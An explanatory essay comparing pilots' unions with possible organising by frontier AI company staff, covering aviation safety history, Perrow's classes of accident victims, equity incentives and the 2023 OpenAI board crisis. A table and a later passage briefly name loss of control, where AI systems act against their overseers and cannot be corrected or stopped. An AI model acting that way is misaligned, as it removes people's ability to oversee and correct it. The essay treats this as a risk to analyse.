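# Could technical staff at AI companies play the safety role that pilots' unions play in aviation?

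## What pilots' unions do for safety, and why AI staff are compared with them

Pilots' unions bargain with airlines over pay, hours and working conditions, and they also do technical work on safety. The largest is the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). Pilots founded it in 1931, and it now represents more than 80,000 pilots at 42 airlines in the United States and Canada, according to ALPA (2026). Half of its founders died in accidents that the union blames on unsafe conditions or equipment.

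Like pilots, researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies (firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models) work every day with a technology that could harm people outside the company, and they are well placed to notice when something is wrong with it. Some have begun to organise. Whether they could play the safety role that pilots' unions play in aviation depends on why those unions can play it, and on whether the same reasons apply at AI companies.

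### The safety work of a pilots' union

US airline bargaining is slow because negotiations have no deadline. ALPA's *Air Line Pilot Magazine May 2026* (2026) reported that pilots at FedEx Express and Air Transport International reached tentative contracts only after five years of talks. Besides bargaining, pilots' unions have five safety functions: advising rule-makers, joining accident investigations, supporting protected reporting, backing members who refuse unsafe work, and publicly challenging the employer.

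The rules come mainly from Congress and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. ALPA co-chaired an FAA committee on pilots' mental health, whose final report included several changes the union had long wanted (ALPA, 2024). In April 2026 the union was pressing Congress to require ADS-B In, a cockpit display that shows crews where other aircraft are in the air and on the ground at airports.

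After a crash, ALPA sends people to the site. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard, including the airliner's two pilots, who were ALPA members. According to ALPA's *Expertise to PSA Flight 5342 Investigative Hearing* (2025), union pilots and staff reached the scene within hours and joined the inquiry as a formal party. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, set up 13 working groups. ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) describes the union as contributing the knowledge of working airline pilots, above all to the groups on operations and human performance.

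Protected reporting lets staff report errors and hazards without punishment, within set limits. US airlines usually provide this through an Aviation Safety Action Program, based on an agreement between the FAA, the airline and the employees' representatives. ALPA hosted a workshop in Minneapolis where its safety representatives, airline managers and FAA officials compared how their programmes were working, according to ALPA's *ASO Update*.

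Defending a pilot who refuses to fly can take a union years. On 3 January 2001 Captain Donald Simonds, who had flown for 33 years without a disciplinary mark, refused to fly the last leg of his day for Pan American Airways because a mechanical delay meant he would land outside the 16-hour limit in an FAA rule, as the FAA interpreted it. The airline disputed that interpretation and fired him on the spot. The other two crew members flew after it threatened to fire them too. The pilots' union ALPA took the dismissal to arbitration and won by two votes to one. The airline sued to overturn the award and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Pan American Airways v. Air Line Pilots Assoc*, 2002). According to ALPA (2002), it still did not take Simonds back until December 2002, when the judge threatened fines of $5,000 a day. Few individuals could have pursued the dispute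 that far alone. ALPA trains volunteers to contest airline discipline at a yearly seminar, which Perkinson (2026) describes in *Fighting the Good Fight*.

Public disputes with the employer are harder to classify, because they often involve both the pilots' own interests and the passengers'. In July 2020 ALPA's unit at FedEx called on the company to suspend operations in Hong Kong, where pilots faced compulsory hospital stays and quarantine camps under COVID-19 rules (ALPA, *FedEx Pilots Face Unacceptable Conditions in Hong Kong*, 2020). FedEx stopped layovers there for several months and then resumed them. In March 2021 ALPA wrote to the chief executive to demand another suspension, copying the transport secretary and members of Congress (ALPA, 2021). That dispute was mostly about the pilots' own health. In 2024 the Allied Pilots Association, a separate union at American Airlines, raised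 a concern that affected everyone aboard when it warned members in a memo of a "significant spike" in safety and maintenance incidents, including tools left in wheel wells (Skift, 2024). Other disputes combine the two kinds of interest. When Aer Lingus pilots voted no confidence in two executives, they were defending a suspended colleague and also claiming that managers who do not fly were interfering in flight operations (The Irish Times, *Aer Lingus pilots vote no confidence in airline executives*, 2025).

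### Why the question reached AI companies in 2026

The technical staff of a frontier AI company are the researchers and engineers who build, train, test or secure its models. They are few, costly to hire and hard to replace. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, published in May 2026, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that this gives them unusual power over what the industry does, but that the power will not last. The companies are trying to automate AI research itself, and one that succeeds can replace its most expensive employees with computer chips. He was writing in the week when UK staff at Google DeepMind voted to unionise, a first at a frontier AI company, and after hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI had signed letters against military uses of their models. Lovely argues that staff should organise because companies break voluntary promises once these conflict with material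 interests. He expects staff to influence military contracts, but does not expect them to turn their employers away from automation.

Kate Andrias, a professor of law at Columbia, put more weight on what the staff know. She wrote in an opinion piece in the Deccan Herald the same month that the people who train the models can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. She also conceded that there has been little organising. Only 1.3 per cent of workers in US professional and technical services belong to unions, compared with 6 per cent in the private sector overall.

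The idea is older than these events. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), proposed a union spanning several AI companies. Such a union could demand that they all slow down at once, so no company would have to fall behind its rivals by slowing down alone.

One commenter on the post thought it far from obvious that AI workers want more caution than their bosses or shareholders do, and called this the main crux. Another recalled reports of people leaving Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too slow. The same commenter said that workers commonly act on dangers to themselves, but much less often on harms that don't affect their own work, such as air pollution. Under a second post, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a commenter who had talked to employees at major AI companies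 had the impression that staff worried less about safety than management did, but described this as based on a small amount of data. Another comment under that post cited the unions of police, dockers and fossil fuel workers, whose interests can differ sharply from society's.

One reply is that workers and companies have different incentives. A company that deploys a powerful model keeps much of the gain and spreads the risk over everybody, while a worker without stock options has a smaller share of the gain and the same share of the risk. But many technical staff at these companies hold stock options, which greatly weakens this argument. The proposal's author gives a second reply, that the relevant comparison is between companies that have to bargain with a union and companies that don't, so nobody needs to show that workers are more cautious than managers. Unionized companies could behave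 more cautiously even with a fairly incautious workforce, if bargaining forces managers to explain decisions and gives the cautious minority some protection. They could also fail to do so, if the union mostly bargains for faster growth and a larger share of it.

None of these pieces mentions pilots. Their claims are about unions in general, and that dispute is hard to settle because each side can cite whichever union supports its view. Pilots' unions are a better test because they have done safety work for more than ninety years, and much of it is documented.

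### The argument by analogy

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Pilots' unions make flying safer than it would otherwise be.
2. They can do this because certain conditions hold in aviation.
3. Technical staff at frontier AI companies meet those conditions, or could come to meet them.
4. Therefore a union of technical staff, or a body like one, could make AI safer.

Seven conditions are candidates for the second step. Pilots are on board, so they are exposed to the harm. Their pay makes them somewhat independent of the airline's profits. They hold a certificate that the regulator grants and the airline cannot take away. The regulator also has rules that pilots can cite. Failures are visible, and an official investigator examines them. The law gives some protection to pilots who speak up or refuse.

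If AI staff lack some of these, the record of pilots' unions is no longer good evidence that organising AI staff would improve safety. Organising them might still help, since they may have strengths that pilots lack, such as scarcity, but that claim would need a separate argument.

### Do pilots' unions make flying safer?

In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on approach to Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. The NTSB cited fatigue, inadequate training and weak oversight, and ALPA took part in the inquiry and then campaigned for stricter rules (Francis, 2025, *In Pursuit of Safety*). ALPA's president testified before a Senate subcommittee four months after the crash (Prater, 2009, *Aviation Safety*). In 2010 Congress passed a law that raised the training and experience that airline pilots need. ALPA's boldest claim is that the fatality rate for US passenger airlines fell by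 99.8 per cent "as a result" (ALPA, 2022).

That figure is weak evidence. The union's release gives no start or end year for the comparison, and fatal airline crashes in the United States are so rare that a single one can change the rate sharply, as the collision near Washington did in 2025. The 2010 act also contained many other safety measures. Fatality risk was already falling steeply before Congress acted. ALPA's *Aviation Safety Action Program Reporting of Security Information* (2017) puts the fall between 1998 and 2008 at 83 per cent, and attributes it to confidential safety reports together with better technology. So by the union's own account, it was only one of several causes of the decline.

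Neither Republic Airways nor the pilots' union is a neutral source on whether the disputed requirement for 1,500 hours of flight experience saves lives. Republic wanted an exemption from the new requirements, so its chief executive had a commercial reason to say there was "no science behind 1500 hours". The rule also helps the union bargain, because requiring more hours limits how many people can compete for pilots' jobs.

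Individual accidents show more clearly what the union adds, though not how much. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, the NTSB traced the likely cause to the centre fuel tank. ALPA contributed to the four-year investigation and argued for changes, and the remedies included systems that make fuel tanks less likely to ignite. Engineers might well have reached the same remedies without the union. United Flight 173 is a better example of the union's value, because the problem was how crews behave under pressure, which working pilots know about. In 1978 the crew became so absorbed in a landing gear fault that they ran out of fuel, and ten people died. ALPA stressed communication and shared decision-making on the flight deck, and the accident became the foundation for crew resource management, the training that teaches every crew member to speak up.

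The more persuasive evidence comes from government bodies, which have no members to serve. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* says that much of the data from reporting programmes would "otherwise be unobtainable", which supports the value of the programmes that unions help to run. In *Closing Remarks before the Airline Pilots Association International Air Safety Forum*, the chair of the NTSB, which investigates accidents, sided with ALPA against the FAA's decision to leave cargo pilots out of stronger limits on flight and duty time. Guests at a union's forum tend to be gracious, but criticising a fellow agency over a specific rule is more than courtesy. The dispute also shows the limit of the union's influence, since ALPA and the NTSB together had not persuaded the FAA.

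A union does not guarantee a healthy safety culture. HeraldNet's *Pilots* reported a dispute over safety at Horizon Air, a regional airline whose pilots belonged to a Teamsters local. The head of flight operations complained of lax habits among the pilots and warned that "if we sit back and do nothing, we will have an accident." The union accused management of undermining the safety programmes, and both sides may have been right.

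To measure how much unions contributed to the improvement, one would want to compare unionized and non-unionized airlines that fly similar aircraft under the same rules. Even that comparison would miss some of a union's effect, because a rule it wins binds every airline and might improve safety at the non-unionized ones too. ALPA's percentages involve no such comparison. The evidence supports the more modest claim that pilots' unions supply expertise and help to bring in reports that investigators and regulators value, and that they press for some rules that independent officials also want. This is enough to make the analogy worth pursuing, but it can't be used to estimate how many lives a similar body could save elsewhere.

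### Necessary, sufficient and helpful conditions

Saying that pilots' unions work "because of" a regulator or a licence can mean that this condition is necessary, sufficient or merely helpful. A condition is necessary if unions cannot work without it, so a single case in which pilots managed without it shows that it was not necessary. It is sufficient if it guarantees on its own that unions work. It is merely helpful if it helps them work more easily or effectively but something else could replace it.

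ALPA's early history shows that a pilots' union can advise rule-makers and criticise publicly without an independent investigator, but can join an investigation only if an official body holds one and lets it in. In the 1930s the federal bureau that regulated airlines also investigated their crashes, and it shut ALPA out of the investigations on the ground that the union was not an interested party. ALPA's founder, David Behncke, still criticised airlines and officials, and spoke at a federal safety hearing in February 1937, according to Freeze (2021), in *Accident Investigation*. Congress created an independent safety board in 1938, after ALPA had campaigned for one, so the union was at work before one of the institutions that now support it existed.

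Formal arrangements are also not enough to sustain a reporting programme once trust has gone. In FLYING's *Trust and ASAP*, an airline pilot describes how the programme at the pilot's own airline ended. The regulator and the pilots' licences were still in place, but pilots and management had fallen out over several issues, including whether the company could use the reports for discipline.

The same condition can also matter more in one industry than in another. For example, legal protection might be necessary for pilots, because an airline can find another captain, but only helpful for an AI researcher while her company cannot replace her, because the company already has a reason not to fire her. A function that lacks a helpful condition is weaker or harder to perform, while one that lacks a necessary condition stops until someone supplies it, though the other four functions may continue.

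In December 1934, Behncke's engines failed ten minutes out of Chicago while his instruments still read normal, and he came down in the treetops at night. He was sure that the inquiry would have blamed him and his copilot if they had died. As Freeze tells it, Behncke came to argue that only pilots could speak for safety in the air, because only their interests matched those of the passengers.

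## Who is hurt when something goes wrong

Behncke's argument rests on personal exposure, the chance that a failure at work physically harms the worker along with the people in the worker's care. A pilot's exposure is close to total. In the collision near Washington, for example, the airline pilots died with their passengers. When discussing how flying became so safe in *Applying Lessons of High Risk Industries to Health Care*, Hudson (2003) notes that pilots share the danger with their passengers. AI staff run no such risk when they train or release a model.

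### What exposure gives a pilot

Pilots' exposure to danger might help their union by giving them a motive for caution, teaching them about the hazard, and leading the public to believe them.

Other pressures can outweigh this motive. Captain Simonds's two crewmates had as much reason as he did to fear a tired crew, but they flew to keep their jobs. Danger can also make people less careful. In extracts from the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who studied accidents in high-risk industries, thought that miners had probably developed a "risk-taking, macho culture" to make sense of what he called a fairly inhuman activity.

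People learn about a machine by working with it, and they can do so without being in any danger. Airline passengers share all of the pilot's danger but learn nothing about the aircraft from it. Space shuttle engineers and technicians did not fly, but they put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given mission at around 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000 or lower. Piccard (2011), in a review of *Normal Accidents*, takes these figures from the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. Like those engineers, AI staff can learn about the systems they work on without being in danger themselves.

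Exposure to danger matters most for credibility. The first American astronauts began as little more than test subjects. They ranked below the designers and ground controllers and had very little to do in the capsule. The public made heroes of them at once, because they were going to ride on rockets that kept blowing up. Perrow, following Tom Wolfe's *The Right Stuff*, suggests that this admiration led the programme to give them some real piloting to do. If so, the danger they faced won them a say in how the system worked. AI researchers take no comparable physical risk when they train a model, so staff who want the public to trust their warnings need some other proof of sincerity, such as giving up valuable shares.

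### Perrow's four classes of victim

Perrow sorted the victims of accidents into four classes in the first edition of *Normal Accidents* (1984). Operators are the people who run the system, along with other workers on the site. Users, such as passengers, take part in the system without controlling it. Outsiders are bystanders, such as people living where an airliner comes down. The last class is future generations, including the unborn. Perrow argued that from the first class to the last, the number of people involved rises steeply, the people at risk receive less in return, and the risks are less well known.

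He had physical accidents in mind, but CAIDA, a research group that studies the internet, has applied the same four classes to online risks, adding future users to the last. The table below applies the classes to a plane crash and to four harms that people fear from AI. Loss of control here means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop the systems.

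| Event | Operators | Users | Outsiders | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | Pilots, usually killed with the passengers | Passengers | Sometimes people on the ground | Rarely affected |
| Cyber intrusion using an AI model | Rarely hurt | Customers, if the intruder reaches their data | The organisations attacked and everyone who relies on them | Rarely affected |
| Biological weapon made with a model's help | At risk only as members of the public | The same | Anyone the disease reaches | Affected if the death toll is large enough |
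| Slow social damage, such as lost skills or trust | Affected like other people, but with more money to protect themselves | Often affected early | Many people, gradually | Possibly the most affected |
| Loss of control over AI systems | In the worst case, everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone, including people who would never be born |

In a plane crash the operators are among the certain victims. In the AI cases they either escape or suffer because everybody does.

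Two of these placements are less certain than they look. Perrow left "run of the mill pollution" out of his scheme because it results from a plant's normal operation, not from an accident. A reviewer in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* complained in 1985 that he gave such gradual damage only a few pages. Slow social damage from AI is similar, since it too can result from normal operation. AI staff are also only partly "operators". They run a model while they train and test it, but customers run it after release, and the staff are then closer to an aircraft's designers than to its pilot.

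In terms of who gets hurt, an AI company is more like a chemical plant than an airliner. Piccard explains that a few skilled operators usually run a plant from a central control room, so most system accidents there hurt few workers or users, and the risk of catastrophe falls on people outside the plant and on future generations. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* puts the death toll from the 1984 toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, at between 4,000 and 10,000. But plant operators still work beside the tanks, while an AI researcher whose model helps someone make a weapon may be on another continent when the harm occurs.

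### Workers who stay on the ground

Air traffic controllers and ground mechanics have a safety role in aviation even though they are not aboard the aircraft, so such a role does not require exposure to the danger. The US controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, takes part in accident investigations and runs a confidential reporting programme with the FAA. Mechanics' unions sign reporting agreements with airlines and the FAA, much as pilots' unions do.

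Being far from the danger doesn't seem to make air traffic controllers careless either. *Organizing for Reliability* includes the FAA's air traffic control in a group of organisations that ran risky operations under time pressure and were, in the best cases, "nearly error free".

The history of protected reporting is a closer comparison, because pilots and controllers faced the same choice. In the late 1960s the FAA sponsored a hazard-reporting scheme that was not supposed to lead to punishment, but neither group supported it. In 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map and a controller's messages. United Airlines' own reporting programme had already warned its pilots about that hazard, but TWA had no such programme. The FAA tried again in 1975, this time with NASA in charge and immunity in all but extreme cases, and the new scheme drew more than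 4,000 reports a year, according to *Normal Accidents*. Pilots had stayed away from the first scheme even though the unreported hazards could have killed them. The second scheme added independence from the regulator and a better guarantee against punishment.

These cases show that unions can do safety work even when their members are not physically at risk. They do not show that such workers could have built the system from nothing, because controllers and mechanics joined an industry in which pilots had already campaigned for an independent investigator. Controllers and mechanics also have a different personal stake, because accidents can be traced to them. When two aircraft collide, investigators soon know which controller was handling them, and when a part comes loose, they know which mechanic last worked on it. AI staff will seldom face that, because diffuse harm is hard to trace to anyone's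 decision.

A pilot who flies from the ground is a cleaner test, because only the pilot's exposure to danger changes. Suppose a cargo airline moves a captain from the cockpit to a desk but keeps the same licence, rules and union. The captain could still refuse a flight, as Simonds did, and win at arbitration. The captain would know somewhat less about the flight, because a pilot at a desk relies almost entirely on instruments, which can mislead, as Behncke's did. But that loss comes from being away from the aircraft, and a captain in a safe seat on board would avoid it.

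The union's credibility would suffer more. A captain who flies from a desk can't tell the public that pilots share their passengers' risk. If the aircraft carries only freight, a crash can kill only people on the ground. Of all aviation jobs, remote piloting is the closest to AI research in who gets hurt. A union of remote pilots could still perform all five safety functions, but it would have to earn trust through its record because its members would no longer be risking their lives.

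### Exposed and still unsafe: merchant seamen

Merchant seamen show that exposure to danger isn't enough to give workers the safety role that pilots' unions play. *Spotlight on Safety* (Loftus, Quick and colleagues, 2019), a paper by an American ships' officers' union and Dalhousie University, reports that about 100 bulk carriers sank in the 1990s and nearly 700 mariners died on such ships. In 2017 the *Stellar Daisy* sank in the South Atlantic, killing 22 of its 24 crew. Seamen also risk prosecution after an accident. The chance that any one of them will be prosecuted is very low, but Seafarers' Rights International's *Seafarers and the Criminal Law* describes the fear of prosecution as real and widespread.

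In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow called shipping an "error-inducing" system and compared it with aviation. Aviation, he wrote, had a pilots' union, congressmen who flew, easily identified victims and culprits, easy access to the courts, and customers who could stay away if they lost confidence. In shipping, by his account, the identifiable victims of accidents were "low status, unorganized or poorly organized", the victims of spills were anonymous and often harmed only after a delay, and elites did not sail on Liberian tankers. Mariners discuss the passage at length in *Why Ships Keep Crashing*, a thread on the forum of the maritime news site gCaptain.

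Aviation and shipping differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much the pilots' union contributed. But one workforce that is exposed to danger and lacks an effective safety role is enough to show that exposure doesn't guarantee such a role, whatever else explains the lack. Hetherington and colleagues (2006) summarise Perrow's explanation as a mixture of how crews are organised on board, economic pressure, the structure of the industry and its insurance, and the difficulty of regulating it across borders, none of which would improve if crews faced more danger.

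The word "unorganized" also needs qualifying. In 1975, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Our Merchant Mariners and Their Unions* complained that American seamen's unions had gained the upper hand and were exploiting both the companies and the government. Ships' officers' unions do safety work too, and gCaptain reported that a congressman had *Spotlight on Safety* entered in the record of a House hearing in November 2019. But these unions often can't protect the captain. Loftus and colleagues write that in badly run companies, a captain who reports safety problems risks being replaced, and other captains learn to keep quiet. Owners can register a ship in a country with light rules and choose the private society that inspects it, so a captain who complains has little support.

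Participants in the gCaptain thread described the same contrast within aviation. One wrote that ALPA's main contribution to safety was making it very hard to fire pilots who refuse to fly in unsafe conditions. Another, who had flown freight, recalled his first employer telling him that he alone could decide whether to fly, but that the company would fire him if he refused. These accounts are anonymous, but they match what happened to Simonds's crewmates. The freight pilot was as likely to die in a crash as an ALPA captain, but without the union's protection he was much less free to refuse an unsafe flight.

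Chemical workers are also exposed to accidents and have little say over safety. *Accidents, Normal* suggests that accidents in petrochemical plants have risen because companies give the most dangerous maintenance to contractors whose staff are non-union, inexperienced and badly paid. The industry's safety statistics leave out deaths among these contract workers.

### If everyone dies, AI staff die too

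Someone who fears a global catastrophe from AI could reply that the staff of AI companies are also exposed, and to something far worse than a plane crash. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI could kill them along with everybody else.

Pilots run the same risk as their passengers, which makes their warnings more believable. The airline's managers are on the ground, so the risk gives pilots different interests from the people giving the orders, and a union can act on that difference. In a global catastrophe, the AI company's executives would die along with its staff. If the prospect of dying were enough to make staff cautious, it ought to make their employers cautious too, and a union would have much less to do. Any difference between them has to come from something else, such as how much money or power each stands to gain if things go well.

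The other weakness is that AI researchers have less control over the danger they face. A pilot who refuses an unsafe flight avoids all of its danger, while a researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous model avoids almost none, because colleagues and rival companies carry on. To use invented numbers, suppose a flight in bad weather has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the pilot, who can remove that risk by staying on the ground. Suppose also that a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10, and that her resignation would cut that chance by one part in 10,000. Resigning would then reduce her own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Her self-interested reason to act is a hundred times smaller than the pilot's, even though the danger she fears is a hundred times greater. She also bears all the personal consequences of resigning, while everyone alive shares the benefit.

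Being at risk from a global catastrophe gives AI staff no more right to speak than it gives a nurse or a farmer, who would die in it too. The danger also doesn't motivate people who don't believe in it, and staff disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher who expects AI to cure the disease she is likely to die of may think that delaying AI is the greater risk to her life.

Shared exposure still matters, because staff who warn of a catastrophe face the danger themselves and employees of rival companies have a common interest in preventing it. It also gives them a reason to act together. If many researchers at several companies refuse the same work, they may reduce the danger far more than one resignation does, so each gets more safety in return for risking her job. Staff have the same stake in survival as the nurse and the farmer, but they know more about the systems. That knowledge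 is their best claim to a hearing, as it was for the shuttle engineers. The Maritime Transportation Research Board, introducing a study of human error at sea that began in 1971, said that seamen had contributed the most to it, ahead of industry and government.

### The harm that reaches staff first

Automation of their own jobs is one harm that does fall on AI staff before most other people. Lovely's case for organising soon depends on it. Unlike a global catastrophe, automation creates a clear conflict with the employer, because the company saves the salaries that its staff lose. Colleagues who have no interest in arguments about extinction may also organise to protect their jobs.

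The conflict overlaps with public safety in one important place. If AI systems take over the work of building their successors, fewer people will be in a position to notice that something has gone wrong, so staff who demand human review of that work would be defending both their jobs and a safeguard. Perrow raised a similar issue about spaceflight when he asked why the designers of risky systems don't eliminate the operators, who are "unreliable, as well as alive". Removing an astronaut from a capsule at least protects someone who could die in it, whereas removing a researcher from an AI company protects nobody from physical danger and leaves one fewer person who might notice a problem.

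But the threat to jobs is a limited substitute for the pilot's exposure. It gives staff no particular reason to worry about biological weapons or cyber intrusions. It also raises the same suspicion of self-interest as the 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots. And a company can pay staff enough to drop their objection, whereas no airline can offer its pilots a payment that makes up for dying in a crash. Generous severance or enough shares could leave a researcher better off after automation than before, even if the public is in more danger.

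## Pay by seniority and pay in shares

An airline pilot's pay depends mainly on how long the pilot has worked for the airline. The union and the company agree on a table of hourly rates, which rise with years of service and are higher for captains and on larger aircraft. The date of hire also determines a pilot's place on the airline's seniority list, which the airline uses to determine who gets the better routes and days off, who becomes a captain, and who is laid off first. Pilots generally lose their seniority when they change airlines, so a captain who leaves for a rival after twenty years normally starts there as a junior first officer on first-year pay.

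So pilots depend heavily on their employer. They lose much of what they have built up if the airline fails or dismisses them, which is why it mattered that ALPA could win Captain Simonds's job back. But they gain almost nothing from any one flight. If a captain holds a departure to have a warning light checked, the airline may lose a lot of money, while the captain's hourly rate and place on the seniority list stay the same. At worst the captain loses a few hours' pay, and contracts commonly limit that loss by guaranteeing a minimum number of paid hours each month. Managers also have little scope to promote an obliging pilot over a cautious one, because the list largely determines promotion.

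Being tied to one airline may even help the union. A pilot who thinks the airline is careless can't easily move to a better one, so it makes sense to stay and complain. An AI researcher who thinks their company is careless can often get a job at a rival within weeks, but may have to give up shares worth a lot of money.

### Shares, options and vesting

Frontier AI companies pay their technical staff partly in equity, which means shares or rights to shares. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option, so the holder gains if the share rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is the company's promise to give the employee a share later. Both vest gradually, often over about four years, and employees who leave early normally lose whatever has not yet vested.

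Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO) that put a market price on these holdings. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) put the staff's combined stake at about $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), the stake consisted of about 1.8 billion options, which staff could exercise for $2.91 on average, and more than 1.1 billion other awards. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which raised the total above $270 billion, an average gain of more than $7 million per employee.

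The average is misleading because early employees hold far more than recent ones. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reported an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, that about 600 employees held more than $100 million each and about 5,100 held more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower valuation. Both firms relied on models because Anthropic does not disclose individual holdings. The company had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its present staff joined after that. Many of them probably hold much less than $44 million, with a larger share of it unvested.

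At the end of September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion. About $73 billion of that had vested, and employees had to stay to receive the rest. The restricted stock units will also take time to vest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported that at mid-year Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for them, over an average of about 2.1 years.

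Employees also cannot sell all their vested shares immediately. Those other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and another 35 per cent after the company publishes its results for 2026. The general restriction on sales lasts up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee who sells the maximum at each opportunity will therefore still hold more than half the original stake well into 2027.

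OpenAI had not listed its shares by August 2026, so its staff have depended on the company to arrange sales. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees were set to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, in a deal that valued OpenAI at $157 billion (Goldman, 2024). In October 2025, more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each. More than 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, according to HODL FM, citing the Wall Street Journal. In August 2026, the company bought back about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to an unnamed source in Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

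These sums give staff an interest in growth that pilots mostly lack. If an airline grounds part of its fleet for a month and remains solvent, most of its pilots are about as well off as before. An AI company that pauses for a month may also remain solvent, but its share price can fall because investors had been paying for rapid growth.

### What a pause would cost an employee

A small calculation makes the conflict easier to see. It is illustrative, and most of its numbers are invented.

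Suppose an employee holds equity worth V, and a pause in training would cut its value by a fraction c. The pause would also reduce by d the probability of a disaster that makes the equity worthless. An employee who cares only about money compares a benefit of dV with a cost of cV, and favours the pause when d is greater than c. The size of the holding makes no difference, because V appears on both sides.

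Most people also care about harm to others. Let H be the weight the employee gives to that harm, in dollars. The pause is now worth it when

d(V + H) > cV, or equivalently d > cV / (V + H).

With c at 10 per cent and H at $4 million, an employee with $1 million of equity favours the pause if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points, because 0.1 × 1 / (1 + 4) is 0.02. With $4 million of equity, the threshold rises to 5 points. The table adds the average holding at Anthropic's IPO price. Its last column covers harm to other people that does not affect the share price, in which case the employee favours the pause if dH > cV.

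| Equity (V) | Required fall in risk if the disaster wipes out the equity | Required fall in risk if the shares keep their value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 points | 2.5 points |
| $4 million | 5 points | 10 points |
| $44 million | 9.2 points | 110 points, which is impossible |

In the middle column the threshold never exceeds 10 points, however rich the employee is, because shareholders also lose from a disaster that ruins the company. Such a disaster is plausible. Anthropic warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

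The last column is more worrying, because equity gives staff no reason to prevent a harm that nobody traces to the company and a strong reason to continue the work that causes it. Equity therefore distorts their judgement most when harm is diffuse, which is also when outsiders are least likely to notice it.

The calculation depends heavily on keeping H fixed. Rich people can afford to give up more money to prevent harm. If H rises in step with V, so that someone with $4 million of equity weights harm to others at $16 million, the threshold stays at 2 points. The tenth million is also worth less to most people than the first, which makes the loss easier to bear.

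The cost of a pause is also uncertain. It might be small if every company paused together or if customers valued the caution, but very large if rivals carried on. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as claiming in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. In that case d might also be small, because a rival could cause the disaster instead.

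The calculation also leaves out the employee's own survival, the risk of dismissal, and the fact that no single employee decides whether a company pauses. It treats d as known, but staff disagree about it, and people with a lot of equity may find it easier to believe that d is small. Finally, it counts the full cost of the pause even where the disaster happens anyway, which makes little difference if disaster is unlikely.

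Commentators disagree about whether staff have more incentive than their leaders to be cautious. *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist for Brookings, argues that employees have "less incentive to maximize the value of company stock at all costs" than their leaders do. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* thought that engineers might want to go as fast as management or faster, partly "for equity reasons". Leaders do hold much larger stakes, with Anthropic's founders holding nearly $20 billion each. But in the calculation above, somebody with $20 billion needs a fall in risk of almost exactly 10 points, and somebody with $44 million needs 9.2. Once equity is many times larger than H, more of it barely changes the result. The difference between leaders and staff is likely to be greatest for recent hires, who hold the least equity.

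### The letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff used their collective power against their own board when they also had a lot of money at stake. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

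OpenAI had been preparing a share sale for its staff that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned, and OpenAI widened it to include former employees, as Palazzolo and Victor reported in *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees*.

The cynical reading is that the staff were protecting a large payout that they were close to receiving and that the board's decision threatened. The other reading is that they trusted Altman, thought the board had behaved incompetently, and feared that the company they had built would collapse. The board had explained very little, and the signatories accused it in their letter of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted to remove Altman, and money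 alone doesn't explain that well. Some people may have signed because nearly all their colleagues had.

More than nine in ten employees signed, so the signatories must have included many who had joined too recently to sell much in that round. This counts against the simplest version of the cynical reading. Recent hires may still have had a financial motive, because their unvested equity would also have lost value if the company fell apart. Microsoft had said it would match the pay of anyone who came over, but a new job with similar pay isn't the same as cash from a sale that is about to close.

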